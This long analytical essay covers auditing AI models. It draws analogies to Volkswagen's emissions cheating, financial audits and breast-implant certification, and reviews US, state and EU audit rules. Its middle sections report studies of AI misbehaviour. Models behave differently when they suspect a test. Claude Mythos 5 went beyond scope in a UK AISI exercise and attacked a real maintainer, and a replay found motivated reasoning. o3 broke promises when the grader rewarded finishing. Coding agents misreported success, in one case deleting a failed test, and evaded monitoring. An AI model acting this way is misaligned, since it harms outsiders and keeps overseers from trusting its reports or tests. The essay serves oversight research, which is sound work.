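American regulators approved new cars by running them on rollers in a laboratory, following a published schedule of speeds. Volkswagen's diesel cars of model years 2009 to 2015 contained software that tracked steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure. When the readings matched a test, in which the speed follows the schedule and nobody needs to steer, the software ran the emission controls fully. It cut them back on the road, where the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the cars emitted 10 to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which harm the lungs. About 482,000 cars in the United States had the software, and about 11 million worldwide.

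The International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit, exposed this while trying to show European regulators that diesels sold under America's stricter limits were clean on the road. It hired engineers at West Virginia University, who put portable measuring equipment in the back of three cars and drove them around California in 2013. A Volkswagen Passat, which they also drove to Seattle and back, emitted 5 to 20 times the limit, and a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit, although both had passed in a California state laboratory. The third, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit, which suggested that the equipment and the routes had not caused the high readings.

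Volkswagen first blamed technical problems and unusual driving conditions, and recalled cars for a software update. California's regulator tested the updated cars and found little improvement. Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015, after regulators refused to approve its 2016 diesels.

The engineers found the problem by measuring the same car's emissions in the laboratory and on the road. More careful laboratory testing alone would not have found it. But the gap between the two results did not prove intent by itself. Other manufacturers' diesels also polluted more on the road, sometimes just because the laboratory test was gentler than real driving. Investigators needed the software and Volkswagen's admission to show that the gap was deliberate.

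### Twenty-seven versions of one model

Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of AI models, shows visitors two anonymous answers to the same prompt and asks which is better. The votes produce a rating for each model, much like a chess player's. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that a few companies could test many private versions there and publish only the results they liked. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing its Llama 4 models.

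If the 27 versions were equally good and chance shifted each rating with a standard deviation of 10 points, the top-rated version would look about 20 points better than it was, even though no single rating was false. This is because the highest of 27 random draws is on average about two standard deviations above the mean.

Singh and colleagues also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all data from the site, while 83 models with freely downloadable weights shared about 30%. When the researchers increased the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a separate test with similar prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%.

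LMArena, which runs the ranking, disputed much of this. It said that any company could submit as many versions as it liked, that it had published its policy on testing unreleased models a year earlier, and that it made no sense to list scores for models the public couldn't use. It objected that ArenaHard uses an AI judge rather than human votes. It also criticised the paper's simulation for assuming that all versions were equally good, which it compared to assuming that basketball's best three-point shooter is no more skilled than other players, only luckier.

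LMArena's last point is partly right, because versions do differ and testing 27 of them partly finds a better model. But "better" here means preferred by Arena's visitors, and the public benefits only if the company releases that same version. Meta's entry that ranked second in April 2025 was an experimental version tuned for conversation. The downloadable version later entered the ranking at 32nd. LMArena said Meta should have made the difference clearer. Both sides had an interest in the dispute, and several of the paper's authors worked for Cohere, which competes on the ranking.

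A developer could commission three private safety evaluations and publish only the one with the mildest findings. An auditor can ask for a log of every model version and test, then retest the released version from scratch. Retesting removes the luck that comes from picking the best of several results, but it doesn't remove the effects of training.

Training towards a test can also happen by accident. SWE-bench Verified asks models to fix 500 real bugs from public software projects, whose discussions and fixes are online and can be collected as training data. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Moghaddam (2025) gave models only the description of a bug, not the code, and asked which file contained it. The best model was right up to 76% of the time, but at most 53% for projects outside the benchmark. Some of the difference may come from the projects' fame, because a model can know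 a popular program well without having seen the answers, but a high score on the benchmark still partly reflects memory.

Safety tests leak in the same way when researchers publish examples and people discuss them online. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview has a section on the risks of "contamination or 'Goodharting'" in training.

### When the model suspects a test

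An AI model shows evaluation awareness when it concludes, rightly or wrongly, that it is being tested. Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to detect when a car was being tested, but a language model may learn to detect tests without anyone programming it to, because its training includes a lot of text about AI tests and long practice in artificial settings. An honest company can therefore still give an auditor a model that behaves differently during the audit. OpenAI acknowledges that evaluation awareness has already influenced the results of some alignment evaluations.

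Researchers most often measure whether a model recognizes a test by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned a test more than 80% of the time in some evaluations, according to *Measuring non verbalised eval awareness*. Counting mentions misses two cases the post describes, in which recognition can shape the reasoning without being named in it, or influence the answer without passing through the written reasoning at all.

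Another method is to question the model afterwards, but the answers depend heavily on the wording. *Do models know when they are being evaluated?* uses 162 different questions for this reason. A leading question may also create the suspicion it is meant to detect.

Experiments are more informative because they change what the model knows about the test and measure how its behaviour changes. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that telling a model it was under evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it the evaluation's purpose improved its results substantially if the stated purpose was correct and worsened them if it was wrong. They also compared six models' decisions in safety tests with comparable decisions in real use. All six did worse in the tests, and the gap was largest for the models that most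 often guessed the purpose wrongly. An auditor who relied on these tests would have thought the models more dangerous than they were, which is the opposite of what happened with Volkswagen.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a contrary result for one of Anthropic's newer models. peralice gave Claude models a task that invited cheating, with and without an opening line stating that the environment measured behaviour. The line cut Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The results come from one task and a couple of days' work, and peralice calls them very tentative. They are also consistent with Hsu and Arnesen's finding, because the line hinted at what the test was about as well as announcing it.

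Models can also suspect a test when there isn't one. A model that mistakes a real situation for a simulation may be less careful, and so can do more damage than if it had suspected nothing.

### The attack in the British test

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute was testing how well Claude Mythos 5 could hack into a simulated network, and had deliberately left internet access on. Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model acted beyond the intended scope and affected real people and organisations. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) states that no real-world harm resulted.

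Mythos 5 had described the people it targeted as simulated. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this was an honest mistake by replaying the incident without internet access and adding up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. When asked directly, Mythos 5 increasingly agreed that an attack would harm a real person, so an auditor who interviewed it would have got reassuring answers. But it went on attacking in every run observed. When the researchers also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 runs.

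The institute then built 100 simulated scenarios to see how common the behaviour was. The table shows how often each model attempted the last step of an attack on an outsider and, when it stopped before that step, the main reason that appeared in its reasoning.

| Model | Attempted the last step | Main reason for stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
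| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The Claude models released after Mythos 5 did much better, but they were also much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their alignment. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of its runs, though when asked afterwards, it identified alignment as at least part of the test's purpose 45% of the time. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether the newer models were better aligned or just better at recognising the test. Either explanation would fit the results, but the models' behaviour in real use would be very different depending on which was true.

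GPT-5.5 sometimes developed attacks but scored zero because it never delivered one. Obstacles were the main reason, so a more capable model with the same tendencies might have scored worse.

The replays bear more directly on intent. Mythos 5 gave more bad reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated than any other model tested, and all of the clearly invalid ones supported the conclusion that let it carry on. Järviniemi and colleagues call this a form of "motivated reasoning" and think the motive was probably to finish the task. This interpretation is reasonable, but they concede that their evidence about causes is indirect, because they lacked information about how Anthropic had trained the model. Their experiments don't show that Mythos 5 wanted to hurt anyone, or that it knew the truth and hid it.

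A model that suspects a simulation may also attack more than it otherwise would because it thinks nothing is real, or less because it thinks someone is grading its conduct. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning described its tool results as fabricated, so its 32% figure is especially hard to interpret. The institute recommends that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. That seems right, since Mythos 5 justified attacking a real person on the grounds that it was in a simulation.

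### When the model knows who is asking

An auditor may reveal who it is just by logging in. Claude Code, for example, shows the model the email address of the user's account. *User awareness in frontier models* (Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, Transluce, August 2026) tested whether this affects Claude's behavior by giving it the same tasks under 280 identities, changing only who the user appeared to be. A quarter of the identities were well-known people in AI, and another quarter were invented people with the same employers.

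With the well-known people, Claude was on average 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had said, and 1.5 points less confident that it could solve hard problems. It also scored other answers 0.11 points lower on a 10-point scale. The effects were larger for some safety researchers. With Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, its confidence that it would act as it had said fell by 5 points, and it was 7.3 points less likely to treat a borderline request as suspicious. Invented colleagues of these people produced smaller shifts in the same direction, so both the name and the employer seem to matter.

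Zhong and colleagues repeated the main comparison on 24 models from six families, and 22 became less confident with Askell. Earlier models often mentioned the user's identity in their reasoning, as GLM-4.6 did in 64% of cases. The newest Claude and GPT models did so in less than 3%, though Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash still did in 63%. Behaviour still shifted in the models that rarely mentioned the user's identity, so a monitor reading their reasoning would usually miss the shift.

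The study changed only the identity, so it gives good evidence that identity caused the shifts, but much less evidence about why. Claude may have learned from ordinary text that conversations involving safety researchers tend to be cautious and self-critical, and imitated that style without trying to impress an examiner. The researchers think the behaviour was almost certainly an accident of training, and found no sign that anyone named had sought special treatment.

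The study also has a selection effect, which the researchers disclose. They ran a pilot and scaled up the tasks in which identity made a detectable difference. Several other tasks, including one in which the model judged whether transcripts showed cheating, showed no such difference. Most of the study measured answers to fixed prompts, so an auditor shouldn't assume that a 1.4-point shift in stated confidence means a similar shift in how the model handles a week of real work.

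### Models that side with the grader

Developers train models with graders, automated systems that score the models' answers. A model might learn to do what the developer intends, or to do whatever the grader rewards. Its behavior is the same in both cases when the grader rewards what the developer intends, so an ordinary test can't show which one it learned.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a 2026 joint study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues found a way to distinguish them. They trained two copies of the same model on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and in the other's, these preferences were reversed. They then gave both copies a task they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

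| Version of OpenAI's o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The two copies differed only in what they had read about the preferences of the grader and the leadership, so their beliefs about those preferences must have caused the difference in behavior. This comparison is stronger evidence than a chain of thought, which may leave out the real reason. Before reading any documents, the late version had already broken the promise at close to the 87% rate. An auditor whose test plainly rewards honesty might therefore see a model that breaks its promise 9% of the time, while users get one that breaks it 87% of the time.

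Højmark and colleagues studied versions of o3 that had not had safety training, so the figures don't describe the product OpenAI sold. The tendency to side with the grader rose during training, but only on some of the coding and alignment tasks. Their definition deliberately leaves open whether a model pursues the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. The second possibility is more worrying for an audit, because such a model would have no reason to keep behaving well once the graders could no longer affect it. An auditor can't determine from the experiment which kind of model they are facing.

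### Surprise checks and secret questions

Unannounced tests work well against companies. The second measurements in Gujarat caught auditors who had not expected them, and an AI auditor could similarly open an ordinary customer account and test the model that the public gets. If Meta had submitted its experimental Llama for a safety audit, such a test would have shown that the public model was different. This method doesn't work for a model that a company uses only internally, because it has no customer accounts.

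Unannounced audits work less well against gaming by the model than by the company, because the model usually has no information about what notice its developer received. Gaming by the model depends on whether the conversation resembles a test, and an unannounced test can look just as artificial as an announced one. Transluce's results suggest that auditors should at least not use their own names.

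Keeping test questions secret prevents them from leaking into the training data, but running the test on a company's servers exposes the questions to the company. Auditors can reduce this risk by testing an isolated copy of the model and retiring questions after use, though replacing them is expensive if specialists have to write the new ones. Secrecy also keeps other scientists from noticing badly worded questions.

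Someone also has to check who has access to a secret test. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a supposedly unpublished set of hard mathematics problems, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch AI, which built the test, did not disclose the funding or the access until around the time OpenAI announced a record score. OpenAI had promised, though only verbally, not to train on the problems, and there is no evidence that it did.

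Even when a test's questions are secret and original, the model may well detect that it is being tested.

### Chiodo and Steinhardt on sampling real use

The mathematician Maurice Chiodo told Krywko that testing environments "cannot be trusted alone" and that auditors must find a way to sample the model "when it doesn't think that you're looking". Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce and co-wrote its study of user identity, was not convinced by sampling random interactions for people to evaluate because, he said, it "doesn't let you anticipate new problems before they happen".

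The Volkswagen case supports both Chiodo and Steinhardt. As Chiodo would expect, only a measurement in real conditions exposed the software. But the engineers took that measurement after the cars had been on sale for about four years, and Steinhardt could reasonably say that this is too late for a model that might do something catastrophic in its first week.

Sampling real use can find problems. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), also from Transluce, studied 8,600 real sessions in which AI agents wrote software. The agent seriously misrepresented its success in about 2% of sessions and seriously evaded monitoring in about 2%. One agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then said it had converted the tests. A sample of this size can catch faults this common but would probably miss much rarer ones.

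Privacy is the main practical obstacle. As OpenAI points out, real conversations are private and companies usually can't share them with outsiders, so the best evidence often stays with the company under audit. Zhang used a public collection and Transluce's own sessions, whose users may not be typical. Embedded evaluators could read a random sample inside the company under the same confidentiality rules as its staff, provided they draw the sample themselves.

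OpenAI has tried to make pre-release testing more like real use. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* describes taking de-identified conversations with a recent model and replaying them with the new one. This partly answers Steinhardt, since a fault peculiar to the new model can show up before any customer encounters it. But the conversations come from people using the old model, and a more capable one will attract new kinds of requests. Comments under the LessWrong post *Predicting LLM safety before release* also mention that model outputs include suspicions of a test even during real use, so perfect realism would not reduce the rate of such suspicions to zero.

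Chiodo and Steinhardt mostly describe different jobs. An auditor can use sampling to check whether the tests gave a true picture of a model already in use, and invented scenarios to look for dangers that have not yet occurred. Auditors need both, and can use sampling to improve the scenarios. OpenAI built new tests from failures it had observed in a long-running model, and found that improving the model on those tests also made it safer in use. Hsu and Arnesen's comparison is the closest AI equivalent of the portable equipment in the back of the Jetta. It would be more convincing if an outside auditor repeated it, because so far the company has done the measuring.

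### Looking inside the model

Auditors could in principle examine a model's internal calculations to detect when it recognises a test without saying so. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioural tests. The rate was higher in the scenarios most relevant to losing control of an AI system, where auditors most need to see the model react naturally.

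Researchers can also reduce a model's recognition of tests and see how its behaviour changes. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes how Anthropic suppressed some of the internal patterns in Claude Sonnet 4.5 associated with fake or suspicious content. The model mentioned tests less often and misbehaved more. This suggests that recognising tests had caused some of its good behaviour, though the same patterns may also have other functions. For example, a model that can no longer tell a fake invoice from a real one might misbehave for reasons unrelated to audits.

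These methods need access to the weights, which most auditors don't have. They are also difficult to check. *The safe to dangerous shift is a fundamental problem* argues that confirming any measure of evaluation awareness requires data from real deployment, where researchers know that the model is not under test. An internal detector that works on laboratory examples might fail in deployment, and laboratory tests could not reveal the failure.

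Reading the chain of thought takes fewer resources, but it is becoming less reliable. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

An auditor can still publish, beside each clean result, how often the model seemed to suspect a test, as the institute did. If two models both score zero on dangerous behaviour, but one mentioned a test in 2% of its runs and the other in 60%, the first model's score is more trustworthy. If neither mentioned a test, the reader also needs to know whether the auditor checked for suspicion in any way other than reading what the models wrote.

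## What the rules require, and what follows a bad audit

In January 1961, diplomats were arguing about how to detect secret nuclear tests. Fred Iklé, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, thought they had neglected what would happen after detection, and said so in a *Foreign Affairs* article called "After Detection – What?" A government tempted to cheat on a treaty weighs what it would gain against how the other side would respond if it found out. If the government expects no response, even perfect detection won't stop it. In March 1936, for example, Germany openly breached the Treaty of Versailles by sending troops into the demilitarised Rhineland, and neither France nor Britain took military action.

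The seventh premise of the case for audits is that someone with the power to act on a bad finding will do so. For company accounts, part of the response is automatic, because the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) generally refuses annual accounts with an adverse audit opinion. A bad audit can therefore cut a company off from the stock market. US law attaches no such consequence to a bad AI audit. When METR found that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the company's own warning threshold, the finding did not oblige any regulator to act.

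### How large a penalty has to be

Game theorists study this problem with the inspection game. Suppose a company gains g by skipping a required safety test. With probability p, someone discovers the violation and punishes it, in which case the company loses the gain and pays a penalty F. On average, skipping the test earns

(1 − p)g − pF

while running it earns nothing extra. Complying therefore pays when

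p > g ÷ (g + F)

If p, the chance that a violation is caught and penalized, is 0.25, a $1 million penalty deters only violations that would gain the company less than about $333,000. If the company keeps its gain after paying the penalty, the limit falls to $250,000.

The probability p is the chance that an auditor finds a violation and a regulator then punishes it. If the auditor finds half of all violations and the regulator punishes half of those, p is 0.25. A perfect auditor would raise p only to 0.5, because the regulator would still leave half of the violations unpunished. The penalty F can include lost customers and higher insurance premiums as well as a fine.

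Raising the fine may not reduce violations if the inspector also acts strategically, as the political scientist George Tsebelis argued in 1989. Suppose an inspection costs a regulator $50,000, always detects cheating, and is worth $500,000 to the regulator when it does. Inspecting is worthwhile only if more than 10% of companies are cheating. If fewer cheat, the regulator cuts back on inspections and cheating becomes attractive again, so violations settle at about 10% whatever the fine. A higher fine leads to fewer inspections instead. If a company would gain $1 million by cheating undetected, raising the penalty from $1 million to $3 million lowers the inspection rate at which cheating breaks even from 50% to 25%.

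The result depends on the regulator being free to inspect less. If a law fixes the inspection rate, a higher fine deters violations. A law requiring annual AI audits would fix how often the auditor comes, but the auditor could still inspect less thoroughly, and the prosecutor could still decide not to sue. People also don't behave exactly as the model predicts. In a laboratory version of the game, the sociologist Heiko Rauhut (2009) found that harsher punishment reduced both inspections and thefts.

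### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI, has no penalties. Leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed it on 29 September 2026. The two-page document describes four layers of control, as Mascellino (2026) explains in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. A company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment, an internal team checks that this monitoring works, an independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls, and an independent committee of the board makes sure the company fixes any problems. The audited company's own board is therefore responsible for responding to a bad audit.

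President Trump called the accord "morally binding". Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a way to enforce it. When asked about misuse of the models, Trump named the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA, but not the Federal Trade Commission, which acts against deceptive business claims. A company that advertised an independent audit it had never commissioned might break the law on deception, which is probably the closest thing the accord has to a legal sanction.

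The accord originally had no deadlines, but the White House published some in December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December each company is due to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee.

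This order is awkward for an audit because the auditors arrive a month before the criteria are due, and each company writes its own criteria. Stan also notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing, so the committees may meet in January with no audit to read. The auditor's task has also become vaguer. The accord asked for an assessment of whether the controls work, but the White House statement describes an auditor hired "to monitor model safety", as quoted from a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

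Avani Desai, chief executive of the assessment firm Schellman, criticizes the accord for not defining who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026) argues in *Schellman CEO* that two developers could meet the same commitment with very different audits, and that one of them might hire the firm that designed its controls. She discloses that Schellman sells AI assurance, and stricter qualifications would probably bring it business. But she is right about the gap, as anyone can confirm by reading the accord.

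### Illinois, California and Virginia

Three states passed laws on outside AI auditors in 2026, but only Illinois requires anyone to have an audit. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act passed the Senate by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). From January 2028, it requires annual audits of developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and whose group earned over $500 million in the previous year. A developer that builds an equally dangerous model with less computing needs no audit. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), by lawyers at Skadden, compares the act with earlier laws in California and New York, which have similar thresholds but no compulsory audit.

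Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the company chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. These rules prevent an obvious bribe, but the auditor still has a reason to please the company in order to be hired again the next year. The auditor can see "all materials reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of published documents. The company may forbid note-taking and require the auditor to read everything on its premises. The audit clause does not mention interviews with staff.

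The auditor reports whether the company has "substantially complied", describes any material deviations and assesses the company's internal controls. The report must also disclose the auditor's methods and any conflicts of interest. Within 30 days, the company publishes a summary and a redacted copy. It also sends the redacted copy to the state, and it may make the redactions the Act permits even when officials request the report. The Attorney General might therefore have to decide whether to sue without seeing the most important evidence.

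In Illinois, a bad audit does not stop a release, and the company need not follow the auditor's recommendations. But a company that breaks its own safety framework violates the law, so an auditor who reports a deviation gives the Attorney General much of the evidence needed for a case. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty, which is at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The money goes into one of the Attorney General's funds, so larger fines might make enforcement more attractive, which would weaken Tsebelis's argument here.

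These sums are small for a frontier developer. Suppose a company could save $100 million by ignoring its framework and avoiding a delayed release, but would lose that saving if caught. With a $3 million penalty, complying makes financial sense only if the chance of punishment exceeds 97%. If the penalty, bad publicity and lost customers together cost $100 million, a 50% chance would be enough. The deterrent in Illinois therefore depends mainly on how customers, investors and insurers react to the published report, and the company decides what to redact from it.

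Other parts of the Act should make violations easier to find. The Act protects safety employees who report violations, and it requires developers to regularly give the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally.

California has started by regulating the auditors. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws in September, CIO Dive reported. The enacted text of one, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until January 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organizations". The agency must also develop procedures for suspending or removing these organizations for reasons such as misrepresentation, conflicts of interest or poor cybersecurity. But the law states that developers don't have to hire one. The companion law, AB 1405, creates a registry of AI auditors and bans unregistered ones from offering or conducting AI audits, according to the Transparency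 Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*.

The software industry group BSA called California's framework for supervising AI auditors premature because the state has no general requirement for AI audits. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) estimated that an earlier version of the registry would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. Still, setting standards for auditors before anyone has to hire them seems better than doing it afterwards. Illinois, by contrast, will require audits with little supervision of the auditors.

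Virginia's HB 797 only directs a state commission to study how to license AI auditors and to recommend legislation. The Transparency Coalition, which advised lawmakers on the Illinois and California bills, expects Virginia to consider a licensing bill in early 2027.

### Where Europe lets companies assess themselves

Under the EU's AI Act, a "high-risk" system must pass a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements, before it goes on sale. For most uses on the high-risk list, including hiring, education and credit scoring, the company does the assessment itself and signs a declaration. So a company could sell hiring software in Paris based on its own assessment, while an employer using that software in New York City would need an independent bias audit.

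The Act requires outside checks mainly for biometric systems, such as face recognition, whose makers have not fully applied the official technical standards, and for AI in products that already need outside approval, such as many medical devices. A notified body does the check. This is usually a private firm that a national authority has designated, and the company being checked chooses and pays it. Its certificates last four or five years at most, and a substantial change to the system requires a new assessment.

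None of these rules apply yet. In July 2026 an amendment postponed the duties for systems on the high-risk list to 2 December 2027 and those for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The European Commission had proposed the delay partly because the technical standards were not ready.

General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have separate rules, which the Commission has been able to enforce since August 2026. A code of practice from July 2025 offers companies a voluntary way to show that they comply. Developers of the most capable models can sign its safety chapter, which commits them to writing a safety framework, sending the Commission a report on each model and having independent outsiders evaluate the model. They can skip the outside evaluation if the model is similar to one already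 shown to be safe, or if a proper search finds nobody qualified. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused, which does not exempt it from the law.

The Commission can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and order a company to restrict or withdraw the model. It can also fine the company up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, 3% is $1.5 billion. If the chance of punishment is 25%, a fine of that size deters gains of up to $500 million, while the largest Illinois penalty deters gains of up to $1 million. But the Commission has never ordered a company to withdraw a frontier model, and giving that order to a large American company would start a political fight, so developers may think the chance of punishment is much lower than 25%.

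| Rules | Who needs an outside check | Who picks the outsider | What the public sees | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | The six signatories, voluntarily | The company | No duty to publish | None |
| Illinois, from 2028 | Developers above the computing and revenue thresholds | The company | A summary and a redacted report | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million per violation |
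| California SB 813 | Nobody | A company that wants an audit | No duty to publish the audit | The auditor can lose its designation |
| Virginia HB 797 | Nobody | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |
| EU high-risk systems, from December 2027 | Some biometric systems and AI in some regulated products | The company, from designated bodies | A conformity mark | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, and withdrawal from sale |
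| EU code for general-purpose models | Signatories with the most capable models, with exceptions | The company | Summaries where necessary | Under the Act itself, up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, and withdrawal |

In systems that provide for an outside check, the company chooses who carries it out, the same arrangement that failed in Gujarat. The main exception is the Commission's power to appoint its own experts.

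### Proposals in Washington

A bipartisan House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would require frontier developers to embed outside evaluators. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that OpenAI supports the bill, and that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed an industry body to test advanced models before release. In July, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind suggested such a body, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority.

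That authority is a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. It works because brokers who deal with the public have to join, it can fine or expel them, and the SEC supervises it. An AI body without such powers could still write useful tests, but a developer that failed one could ignore the result or leave.

Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". Her list includes measurement standards, ways to tell relevant outsiders about failed checks, and a duty to fix what the testers find. Illinois has parts of the first two, but no such duty.

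Dario Amodei's proposals come closest to giving a failed test an automatic consequence. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, he outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and limits on the pace of the whole industry. Government agencies or third parties they license would test every frontier model, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). The government could block a model's release, or even its internal training and use, if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Amodei wants these decisions to follow a defined administrative procedure so that they aren't arbitrary or secret.

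Amodei has commercial interests in the outcome. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), a response to Amodei's earlier essay, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Rules that match what Anthropic already does would also cost it less than they would cost its rivals. But Karpf objected mainly to letting the industry police itself, and a government power to block Anthropic's own models would partly answer that objection.

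These proposals may not become law soon. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January and have promised to make AI a priority, but Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton he expects President Trump to veto any regulation.

### Who checks the auditors

After Enron's collapse, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002 to supervise the firms that audit public companies. The board inspects the largest firms every year and most others every three years. Its inspectors review some finished audits to check whether the auditor had enough evidence for its opinion. The board can fine firms and bar them from auditing public companies. A levy on public companies and brokers funds most of the board's work.

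The US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board found that in 46% of the audits it inspected in 2023, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence for its opinion. In 2024 the figure was 39% overall and 20% for the four largest firms. These rates don't mean that the accounts were wrong, and they overstate how common the problem is because the board deliberately selects many risky audits. Still, they show that experienced auditors often fall short, even with settled standards and a regulator watching. Nobody has comparable figures for AI auditors.

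Auditors can also game the inspections of their own work. KPMG hired former board staff who obtained the board's confidential lists of audits due for inspection, and the firm then reworked some of the files. In 2019 KPMG paid the SEC $50 million over this and over cheating in its staff's training exams. In 2025 the House voted to abolish the board itself and give its duties to the SEC, but the plan failed in the Senate. The board's chair stepped down that July at the SEC chairman's request.

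Accreditation is a lighter form of supervision. An accreditation body checks that a certifier has competent staff, proper procedures and rules on conflicts of interest, often by watching some of its audits. An accredited certifier is less likely to be a sham, but accreditors usually depend on fees from the certifiers they check, so they have the same conflict of interest as the certifiers. The Italian firm RINA was accredited for SA8000 when it certified the Ali Enterprises factory.

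### The breast-implant lawsuits

Courts can also punish a careless auditor, though they may take a long time. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants to several hundred thousand women. For about a decade, it filled many of the implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. Its notified body was TÜV Rheinland, a German firm separate from TÜV SÜD, which certified the Brumadinho dam. TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance, so staff could hide the industrial silicone. French health inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010, after surgeons reported unusually many ruptures.

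PIP collapsed and its founder went to prison, which left TÜV Rheinland as the main defendant with money. A German patient, Elisabeth Schmitt, argued that TÜV Rheinland could have discovered the fraud from PIP's invoices and delivery notes. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a notified body had no general duty to visit unannounced, test the implants or read business records, but did have to act on signs that a device might not meet the requirements. The court left liability to national law, and Schmitt lost in Germany. French courts contradicted one another for years before the Paris Court of Appeal confirmed in May 2021 that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent. The firm says PIP deceived it too.

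An auditor deciding how carefully to work this year will discount a penalty that might arrive in eleven years. The legal duty was also narrow. An auditor had to investigate warning signs, but it could avoid seeing most of them by announcing its visits and reading only what the manufacturer offered. EU law now requires auditors to make a surprise visit to makers of such devices at least once every five years. An AI law could similarly set minimum requirements for auditors, such as choosing their own samples and comparing computing records with the list of declared models.

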